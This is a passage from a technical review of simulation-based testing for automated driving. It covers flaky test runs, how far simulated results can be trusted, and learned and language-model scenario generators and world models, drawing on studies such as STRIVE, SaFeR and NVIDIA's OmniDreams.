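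The share of flaky tests, whose results vary when the same scenario is rerun, differs so much between studies that a tester has to measure it for each set-up. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky and were discarded. *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) reports varying results in 31.3% of 128 five-minute scenarios from a public CARLA benchmark. Each scenario was run ten times with TransFuser++, a neural driving system whose own randomness had been switched off. At one junction, the car sometimes got through safely, sometimes blocked the way, and sometimes hit one or more vehicles.

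Osikowicz and colleagues count a scenario as flaky if the number of any type of violation changes between repeated simulations, for example if the car runs one red light the first time and two the second. The share of scenarios that switch between a clean pass and a failure is therefore at most 31.3%. They found no flaky scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. This makes MetaDrive more repeatable but not more faithful to real driving, because a simulator can produce the same wrong result every time.

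#### What a flaky run does to a search

A search normally scores each scenario from a single simulation. Suppose scenario X usually leaves a gap of 1.5 m between car and pedestrian, but leaves only 0.2 m in its one run. Scenario Y leaves 0.5 m every time. The search ranks X as more dangerous, may drop Y, and uses its next runs on variations of X, most of which turn out to be harmless. NSGA-II makes this worse by keeping X's score without running X again, so one unrepresentative run can keep X in the population for many generations.

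Flakiness also adds spurious failures to the search results. Suppose a search tries 1,000 harmless scenarios, each with a 1 in 50 chance of a spurious crash, and five scenarios that always fail. It will report about 25 failures, about 20 of them spurious. Rerunning each failure once and dropping those that don't recur would remove nearly all the spurious ones, since each has only a 1 in 50 chance of crashing again.

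Rerunning only the scenarios that failed misses dangerous ones that happened to pass. A scenario that fails in three runs out of ten has a 70% chance of passing a single run. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it fail. At nine runs each, a search limited to 410 runs could try only about 45 scenarios.

Amini and colleagues measured the effect by comparing two versions of random testing, one that ran each test once and one that ran it several times and kept the lowest (worst) score. Across the five set-ups, the second version found between 12 and 888 more failures. Part of this increase is expected, because the lowest of several scores can never be higher than the first. The result still matters for the comparisons between search algorithms earlier in this report, since an algorithm can appear to find more failures because it runs similar scenarios more often.

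Whether to keep the worst score depends on where the variation comes from. The collision with the cyclist, which happens only in some runs, may be a real hazard, because the timing of events also varies on real roads. A tester who discards every flaky test would miss it. The car's crash into the building is probably a simulator fault, and keeping the worst score would lead the search to it. Osikowicz and colleagues draw a related distinction between variation that a simulator's designers intended, such as drivers who choose their actions at random, and variation that nobody intended. Testers can control the first kind by fixing the random seed.

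Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a flaky test from a single run. In three of the set-ups, the classifiers reached F1 scores of 82% to 96%, clearly better than a simpler method that had to run each test at least twice. A tester could use such a classifier to repeat only the tests it flags as flaky.

Flakiness also causes problems after the search, when delta debugging removes parts of a failing scenario one at a time to find the smallest scenario that still fails. If removing a parked car makes the crash disappear, the car seems to matter, but the crash may just not have happened in that run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses this problem and shows that the variation now comes from the system under test as well as from the simulator. Robots that choose their movements with a generative model can respond to the same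 instruction with different actions, even from the same starting scene. Even a perfect simulator would give varying results for such a robot, so the quantity to estimate is how often a scenario fails.

### The evidence still missing

Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that a difference between simulation and reality matters for testing only if it changes what the driving system does and that change alters the test's verdict. For example, a simulated pedestrian may look wrong to a person but be detected at the same distance as a real one. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not tell how many of the 235 studies checked for both effects.

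Benchmarks should run the same system through matched scenarios in simulation and on a physical vehicle, and report all four combinations of pass and fail, as in the table for the model car. They should count routine and borderline scenarios separately. If 90% of the scenarios are easy, a simulator can agree with reality on 90% of verdicts and still be wrong on all the borderline ones, which are the kind a search produces.

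How faithful a simulator must be also depends on what it is used for. A simulator used to choose between two versions of a planner only has to rank them correctly. When the gap is as wide as the one between ANYmal's two planners, the simulator could be wrong about many individual layouts and still rank the better planner first. Estimating a crash rate requires correct results on rare, borderline cases, and no study in the mapping establishes how much fidelity that takes.

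Uncertainty about the simulator's accuracy also needs to be estimated separately, because repeated runs reduce only random error. One approach is to run a small set of scenarios both in simulation and physically, then use the differences to correct the larger set of simulated results. This correction is reliable only for conditions like those in the paired tests, so pairs collected in dry daylight cannot reliably correct results for rain at dusk.

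This kind of evidence also goes out of date, because a new camera, a retrained network or a simulator update can change which errors matter. Lambertenghi and colleagues found no established way to tell which earlier comparisons still apply. They suggest making controlled changes and checking whether repeating only some of the physical tests reveals the same disagreements as repeating them all.

Regulators and safety assessors already ask for some comparison between simulated and physical tests. United Nations guidelines recommend making this comparison and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, the European crash-rating programme, also includes physical checks in its virtual testing, but it lets the simulated car receive perfect information about its surroundings. A car that brakes well in these simulations could therefore still react late to a dark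 figure at dusk.

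## Combining wide search with realistic scenarios

Even a perfectly accurate simulator will run an impossible scenario if a search generates one. Search tools keep scenarios realistic in six main ways, each with a drawback.

| Way | How it works | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | The search may pick only values within set bounds | Every realistic scenario outside the bounds |
| Penalty | An unrealistic scenario loses points in the fitness function | Either realism or rare hazards, depending on the size of the penalty |
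| Second objective | The search looks for the best trade-offs between danger and realism | Runs spent on harmless, ordinary scenarios |
| Filter afterwards | The search runs freely, and a check then discards unrealistic failures | Every run spent on a discarded failure |
| Recorded start | The search makes changes to a situation that really happened | Situations far from any recording |
| Learned generator | The search varies the input of a model trained on recorded traffic | Whatever the model did not learn |

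Many tools combine several of these. Dynasto penalises invalid crashes in its reward, for example, and Surrealist starts from recorded drone flights.

The size of a penalty can change which scenario the search ranks higher. Suppose scenario A scores 10 for danger and 4 for strangeness, while B scores 7 and 1. If each point of strangeness subtracts half a point from the danger score, A ends up with 8 and B with 6.5. If it subtracts two points, A ends up with 2 and B with 5. If realism is a second objective instead, neither scenario dominates the other, so NSGA-II keeps both and nobody has to choose a weight. But it also keeps scenarios in which nothing happens, because no other scenario is more realistic.

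OSG, a 2025 tool covered in the industry review by Song and colleagues, combines an estimate of how natural a scenario is, learned from real traffic, with a measure of risk such as time to collision. The tester can adjust the balance between the two by choosing how risky the generated scenarios should be.

### One budget, two sets of failures

A filter and a hard limit can lead an engineer to different faults. In this invented example, the car under test follows another car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the car in front brakes to a stop. The car under test takes 1 s to react, then brakes as hard as the road allows, at 8 m/s² on a dry surface or 4 m/s² on a slippery one. The search varies the surface, the braking of the car in front and the gap between the cars.

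One engineer lets the car in front brake at up to 8 m/s² and afterwards discards crashes in which it brakes harder than the surface permits. Another limits its braking to 4 m/s² from the start, because that is possible on both surfaces. Each search spreads four runs across its range, then uses four more to move further in the direction of the worst result. The score is the smallest gap between the cars during a run or, if they collide, the negative of the extra distance the car behind would have needed.

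| Run | Search with a filter | Score | Search with a hard limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry, 8 m/s², 18 m | −2 m | Dry, 4 m/s², 18 m | 14 m |
| 2 | Dry, 5 m/s², 30 m | 23 m | Dry, 2.5 m/s², 30 m | 28 m |
| 3 | Slippery, 4 m/s², 35 m | 15 m | Slippery, 2 m/s², 35 m | 33 m |
| 4 | Slippery, 7 m/s², 25 m | −16 m | Slippery, 3.5 m/s², 25 m | 12 m |
| 5 | Slippery, 7.5 m/s², 24 m | −19 m | Slippery, 3.8 m/s², 21 m | 4 m |
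| 6 | Slippery, 8 m/s², 22 m | −23 m | Slippery, 4 m/s², 19 m | −1 m |
| 7 | Slippery, 8 m/s², 20 m | −25 m | Slippery, 4 m/s², 17 m | −3 m |
| 8 | Slippery, 8 m/s², 17 m | −28 m | Slippery, 4 m/s², 16 m | −4 m |

The filter discards runs 4 to 8, because no car can brake that hard on the slippery road. It leaves one failure, an emergency stop on a dry road. The hard limit produces three failures, all on the slippery road, and could never have produced the emergency stop. Both kinds of crash can really happen, but each search found only one kind.

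A braking limit that depends on the surface (8 m/s² when dry, 4 m/s² when slippery) would allow both. Engineers can write that rule because the physics of braking is well understood. Nobody has an equally simple rule for how drivers merge, hesitate or cut in, so researchers train models on recorded traffic.

### Searching inside a learned traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, an early tool of this kind. It uses a neural network, trained on a public collection of recorded city drives called nuScenes, that takes a map and two seconds of traffic and generates the next six seconds. Each vehicle has a *code*, a short list of numbers that selects one of its possible futures. The set of all possible codes is called the *latent space*, and the network also learns how likely each code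 is.

The search works on the codes instead of the vehicles' paths:

1. STRIVE takes a recorded scene and finds the codes that reproduce it.
2. The network turns the codes into motion, and the planner under test drives through the resulting traffic.
3. STRIVE measures how close each vehicle came to the planner's car.
4. It adjusts the codes of all the other vehicles slightly to bring one of them closer, and repeats from step 2.

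The planner is a black box, so STRIVE cannot directly calculate how a change in the latent code would affect the planner. Instead, it uses the traffic network to imitate the planner and keeps correcting the imitation to match the real planner.

Penalties keep the search near realistic traffic by subtracting points for unlikely codes, for moving away from the recorded scene, and for crashes between other vehicles. If a code is a single number that follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the penalty for an unlikely code is half the square of that number. A slightly early lane change with code 1 loses 0.5 points. A swerve into the planner's path with code 4 loses 8 points, because code 4 is about 3,000 times less likely than code 0, the most typical one.

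nuScenes contains no collisions, so the network rates the motions that lead to one as very unlikely. With the full penalty, the other vehicles had difficulty hitting the planner at all. Rempe and colleagues therefore nearly removed the penalty for whichever vehicle was closest to a collision. This made crashes possible, but it also means that the realism check is weakest for the vehicle that causes the crash. That vehicle still obeys simple equations of motion, so it cannot slide sideways.

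STRIVE's changes to the scenes made a rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of them, up from 1.2%. For 86.8% of these crashes, a further search found a path that would have avoided the collision. That search keeps the attacking vehicle's path fixed, so the path it finds can start avoiding the collision before a driver would have any reason to react.

Rempe and colleagues also compared STRIVE with a search that directly adjusts one vehicle's acceleration and steering. In scenes where both methods caused a crash, STRIVE's attackers accelerated about half as hard (0.98 against 2.00 m/s²) and left the drivable area less often (10.8% against 16.5%). The comparison shows that the learned model made the crashes more natural, but it doesn't measure how many real hazards the model kept the search from finding.

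### Hazards missing from the recordings

A learned generator can combine recorded behaviours in new ways, such as a sharp lane change followed by hard braking, but it cannot produce anything its designers left out. For example, STRIVE uses only cars and trucks, so it cannot generate scenes with pedestrians.

Limits on motion can also exclude hazards. *SaFeR* (Cui, Liang and colleagues, 2026) builds traffic from a vocabulary of 3,969 small movements, each combining a turning rate with an acceleration from −5 to 5 m/s². It therefore cannot produce the 8 m/s² emergency stop in run 1 of the invented example, even if the training data contain such a stop.

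Adding crash data can fill some gaps. *RCG* (2025) uses real crashes to guide an existing generator, SEAL. The guided version produced more near misses, more glancing impacts and more collisions that the ego vehicle initiated. Crash data helps only with hazards that have already caused recorded crashes, most of them involving human drivers.

Studies define realism differently. *RCG* does not penalise an attacking vehicle for leaving the road, because vehicles often do so in real crashes. *AnchorDrive* (2026), *CCFM* (2026) and *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) all count leaving the road as a sign of poor realism, which lowers a generator's score.

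### Scenarios written by language models

Accident reports describe hazards that driving logs seldom contain, and language models can turn these reports into scenarios. *Txt2Sce* starts from 387 reports of crashes involving automated vehicles in California. Removing rear-end collisions left 180 reports, which were then grouped by similarity. A language model, DeepSeek, extracted the road users, their positions and their actions. People corrected its few mistakes, and the tool produced 33 starting scenarios in the OpenSCENARIO format.

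The developers checked all 33 by hand and judged that 31 matched their reports. The tool then changed the speeds, paths, vehicle types, weather and obstacles to produce 4,373 scenarios of 1,519 types. After removing near-duplicates, the developers ran 1,832 of them on Autoware and recorded 1,788 unexpected behaviours. Nearly two thirds of these were jerky or abrupt driving, and 179 were collisions.

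Nobody checked whether the altered scenarios were realistic. The tool links some conditions, for example by lowering the road's friction in rain. But it draws the sun's elevation angle from −180° to 180°, while the real range is −90° to 90°, so about half of the values it draws are impossible. A search that starts from realistic scenarios can still produce unrealistic ones if the later changes have no limits.

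In *AnchorDrive*, a language model plays out a dangerous scenario, and a diffusion model then regenerates the vehicles' movements so that they resemble real driving. In principle, this combines unusual scenarios with natural motion. The study measures how often the attacker hits the ego vehicle, how often any vehicle leaves the road, and how often other vehicles hit one another by accident. The last measure is useful because a generator that steers every vehicle towards danger can cause collisions that have nothing to do with the system under test.

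*CCFM* generates traffic with flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and enforces a collision during generation. Its realism score compares the acceleration and jerk of the surrounding vehicles with recorded driving. The only check on the attacking vehicle is a separate count of how often it leaves the road, so a scenario with natural traffic and an implausible attacker could score well on realism.

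### What tighter limits cost

Most of these studies report danger and realism at a single setting. *SaFeR* is more informative because it varies how strictly the search is limited to realistic movements. Every half second, a learned traffic model ranks the attacker's 3,969 possible movements by how likely a human driver would be to make them. The search may choose only from the top n, and it picks the one that brings the attacker closest to the ego vehicle. A second network estimates whether the ego vehicle could still escape, and the search avoids movements that would make a crash inevitable.

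The first column below is the share of scenarios in which the attacker hit a car that replayed its recorded drive. The second is the share that a reacting planner got through safely. The third measures how much the attacker's speeds differ from recorded ones, with 0 meaning a perfect match.

| Movements allowed (n) | Hit the replayed car | Planner got through | Difference from recorded speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
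| 10 | 20.3% | 90.1% | 0.153 |
| 20 | 76.1% | 86.5% | 0.161 |
| 50 | 79.4% | 81.7% | 0.495 |
| 100 | 80.5% | 80.1% | 0.517 |

Increasing the number of movements from 10 to 20 nearly quadrupled the collisions and hardly affected realism. Increasing it from 20 to 100 added only four percentage points to the collision rate, while the difference from recorded speeds more than tripled. In this test, most collisions came from movements that the model rated as fairly likely, so including unlikely ones helped the search little.

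The limit on inevitable crashes also lowered the collision rate only a little. The replayed car was hit in 76.1% of the scenarios with the limit and 82.7% without it. The planner got through 86.5% of the scenarios with the limit, but only 52.7% of those without it.

Cui and colleagues treat the planner's success as evidence that a scenario is fair. But testers look for fair scenarios that the planner fails. When the planner crashes, a tester can't tell from the figure whether it made a mistake or the crash was unavoidable. Telling these apart would take a second, better driver or one of the avoidability tests described earlier.

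The table therefore measures a trade-off between danger and realism. It does not measure coverage, because 80 collisions of one type count the same as 80 different ones. Other studies come closer to measuring variety:

- *Adv-BMT* (2025) reports a trade-off between diversity and realism. Its scenarios were more varied than those of three earlier methods, whose speeds and accelerations were slightly closer to recorded driving. But the methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the variety caused the loss of realism.
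- *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* measures collisions, off-road driving and the spread of impact points around the ego vehicle. It finds that methods tied to a recorded starting layout produce less varied collisions. Its developers instead begin with the moment of impact and generate the motion that leads to it, and they argue that this gives both variety and plausibility.

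The spread of impact points is also a rough measure of variety because it is a standard deviation. A generator that produces only head-on and rear-end collisions can score higher than one whose impacts are spread evenly along the car. If the front is +1 and the rear is −1, the first scores 1 and the second about 0.58.

None of these studies tightens one generator's realism limit step by step, with a fixed budget, and counts the distinct valid failures at each step. They show that extreme danger can reduce realism, but they mostly assume that wide coverage does too. Their results are also hard to compare. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* and found no standard way to measure scenario quality.

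### World models: demonstrations and measurements

The generators described so far mostly produce the motion of vehicles. World models can also generate the sensor data a car would collect as it drives, so a tester can run the whole driving stack in a scene that nobody has recorded.

In February, Waymo (2026) announced a world model that generates both camera images and lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Waymo adapted it to driving so that it could show situations its cars had never met. An engineer can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, move other road users, or send the car down a different route from the one it drove. Waymo's examples include a tornado, an elephant, and a flooded residential street with furniture floating in it.

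This is a promising way to supply hazards missing from driving logs, but the announcement consists of demonstrations. Waymo gives no figures on whether its software reacts to a generated flood as it would to a real one. The lidar data are especially open to question, because the model learned about rare objects from ordinary video and Waymo had to train it to translate that knowledge into laser returns.

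Even if a world model can generate a hazard, the car may still mishandle it. *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese trade column, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May 2026 because some could not avoid flooded parts of the road, and 3,871 in June because some might drive into closed roadworks on motorways. The column rightly adds that the recalls cannot simply be blamed on the world model, since the same mistake can come from perception or from how the car weighs one risk against another.

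NVIDIA has published measurements for its own model, OmniDreams, which it trained on 21,000 hours of driving. During a closed-loop test, a separate simulator tracks the positions of everything in the scene and OmniDreams generates the camera images (*NVIDIA OmniDreams*, technical report, 2026).

NVIDIA ran a vehicle detector and a lane detector on generated versions of 1,000 clips that it had kept out of training. The detectors scored slightly better on clips from the fast generator used for closed-loop tests than on clips from a slower offline version. The published comparison does not include the detectors' scores on the original footage, so it does not show how far the generated images are from real ones.

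A second check compared four driving systems on 501 scenes in both OmniDreams and NuRec, a simulator that reconstructs recorded drives. One system was built on OmniDreams itself, and the other three were the same model, Alpamayo 1.5, with four, two and one cameras. Both simulators ranked all four systems in the same order. This is encouraging for a developer choosing between versions, but four systems are few, and a system with fewer cameras would be expected to do worse anyway. The check involved no driving on real roads, and it provides little evidence about storms or other unrecorded situations because NuRec is most accurate close to the recorded route.

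Other companies make similar claims with less detail. The British company Wayve says that tests with its world model, GAIA-3, closely match real-world results in early studies, and that testers now reject about a fifth as many synthetic tests as before, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Baidu wants a world model because replayed traffic cannot react to the car, and because each new version of its software needs more than 700,000 km of road testing, according to Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026). Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

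### What engineers want from generated scenarios

For their 2026 review, Song and colleagues asked practitioners at one car company what they needed. Four of them proposed 12 questions, and five rated the questions from 1 to 5. Two questions about *end-to-end* systems, in which one neural network does most of the driving, tied for first at 4.4. One was how testing should change for such systems, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete. The question of whether a simulation can be trusted came next, at 4.2. With five raters, that difference is one point from one person, so the three are practically equal.

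A literature search then found 1,389 papers, of which 17 addressed the two top questions. Sixteen propose ways to generate critical scenarios, and only one deals with completeness. This imbalance is partly due to the selection, which excluded work not explicitly about end-to-end systems. Still, research has concentrated on finding more failures, while the engineers also want to know when they have tested enough.

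The team presented the 17 papers to 21 practitioners, who preferred methods that learn from real traffic, restrict what the search may generate, or model natural interactions. They also valued the tests by Li and colleagues that place a car at the limit of what it can safely handle. They found MORLOT's scenarios hard to interpret and warned that searching only for requirement violations may produce unrealistic scenarios.

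The practitioners did not reject a test just because it looked strange. They considered a printed T-shirt designed to confuse the driving software highly relevant, because they had seen similar problems in practice, where clothing colours caused perception software to miss pedestrians partly or completely. But they doubted that a real camera would ever record a pattern of tiny pixel changes across a whole image.

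Several obstacles kept practitioners from using the tools. Many of the company's scenarios are recordings that engineers cannot freely edit, so a search has little to vary. The generative tools often chain several models together, which makes them hard to fit into existing test systems. Practitioners also asked how the methods handle the large number of parameters in even a simple scenario, and wanted a common framework for comparing the methods. They gave these opinions after presentations, without trying the tools.

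The one paper on completeness, from 2023, describes a method that selects recorded examples of a driving skill, such as changing lanes, learns how their parameters vary together, and generates plausible variations. The practitioners found it highly relevant because they already test in a similar way. The paper does not establish how much coverage a developer should aim for or can achieve, how to measure it, or how the result supports a claim that the car is safe.
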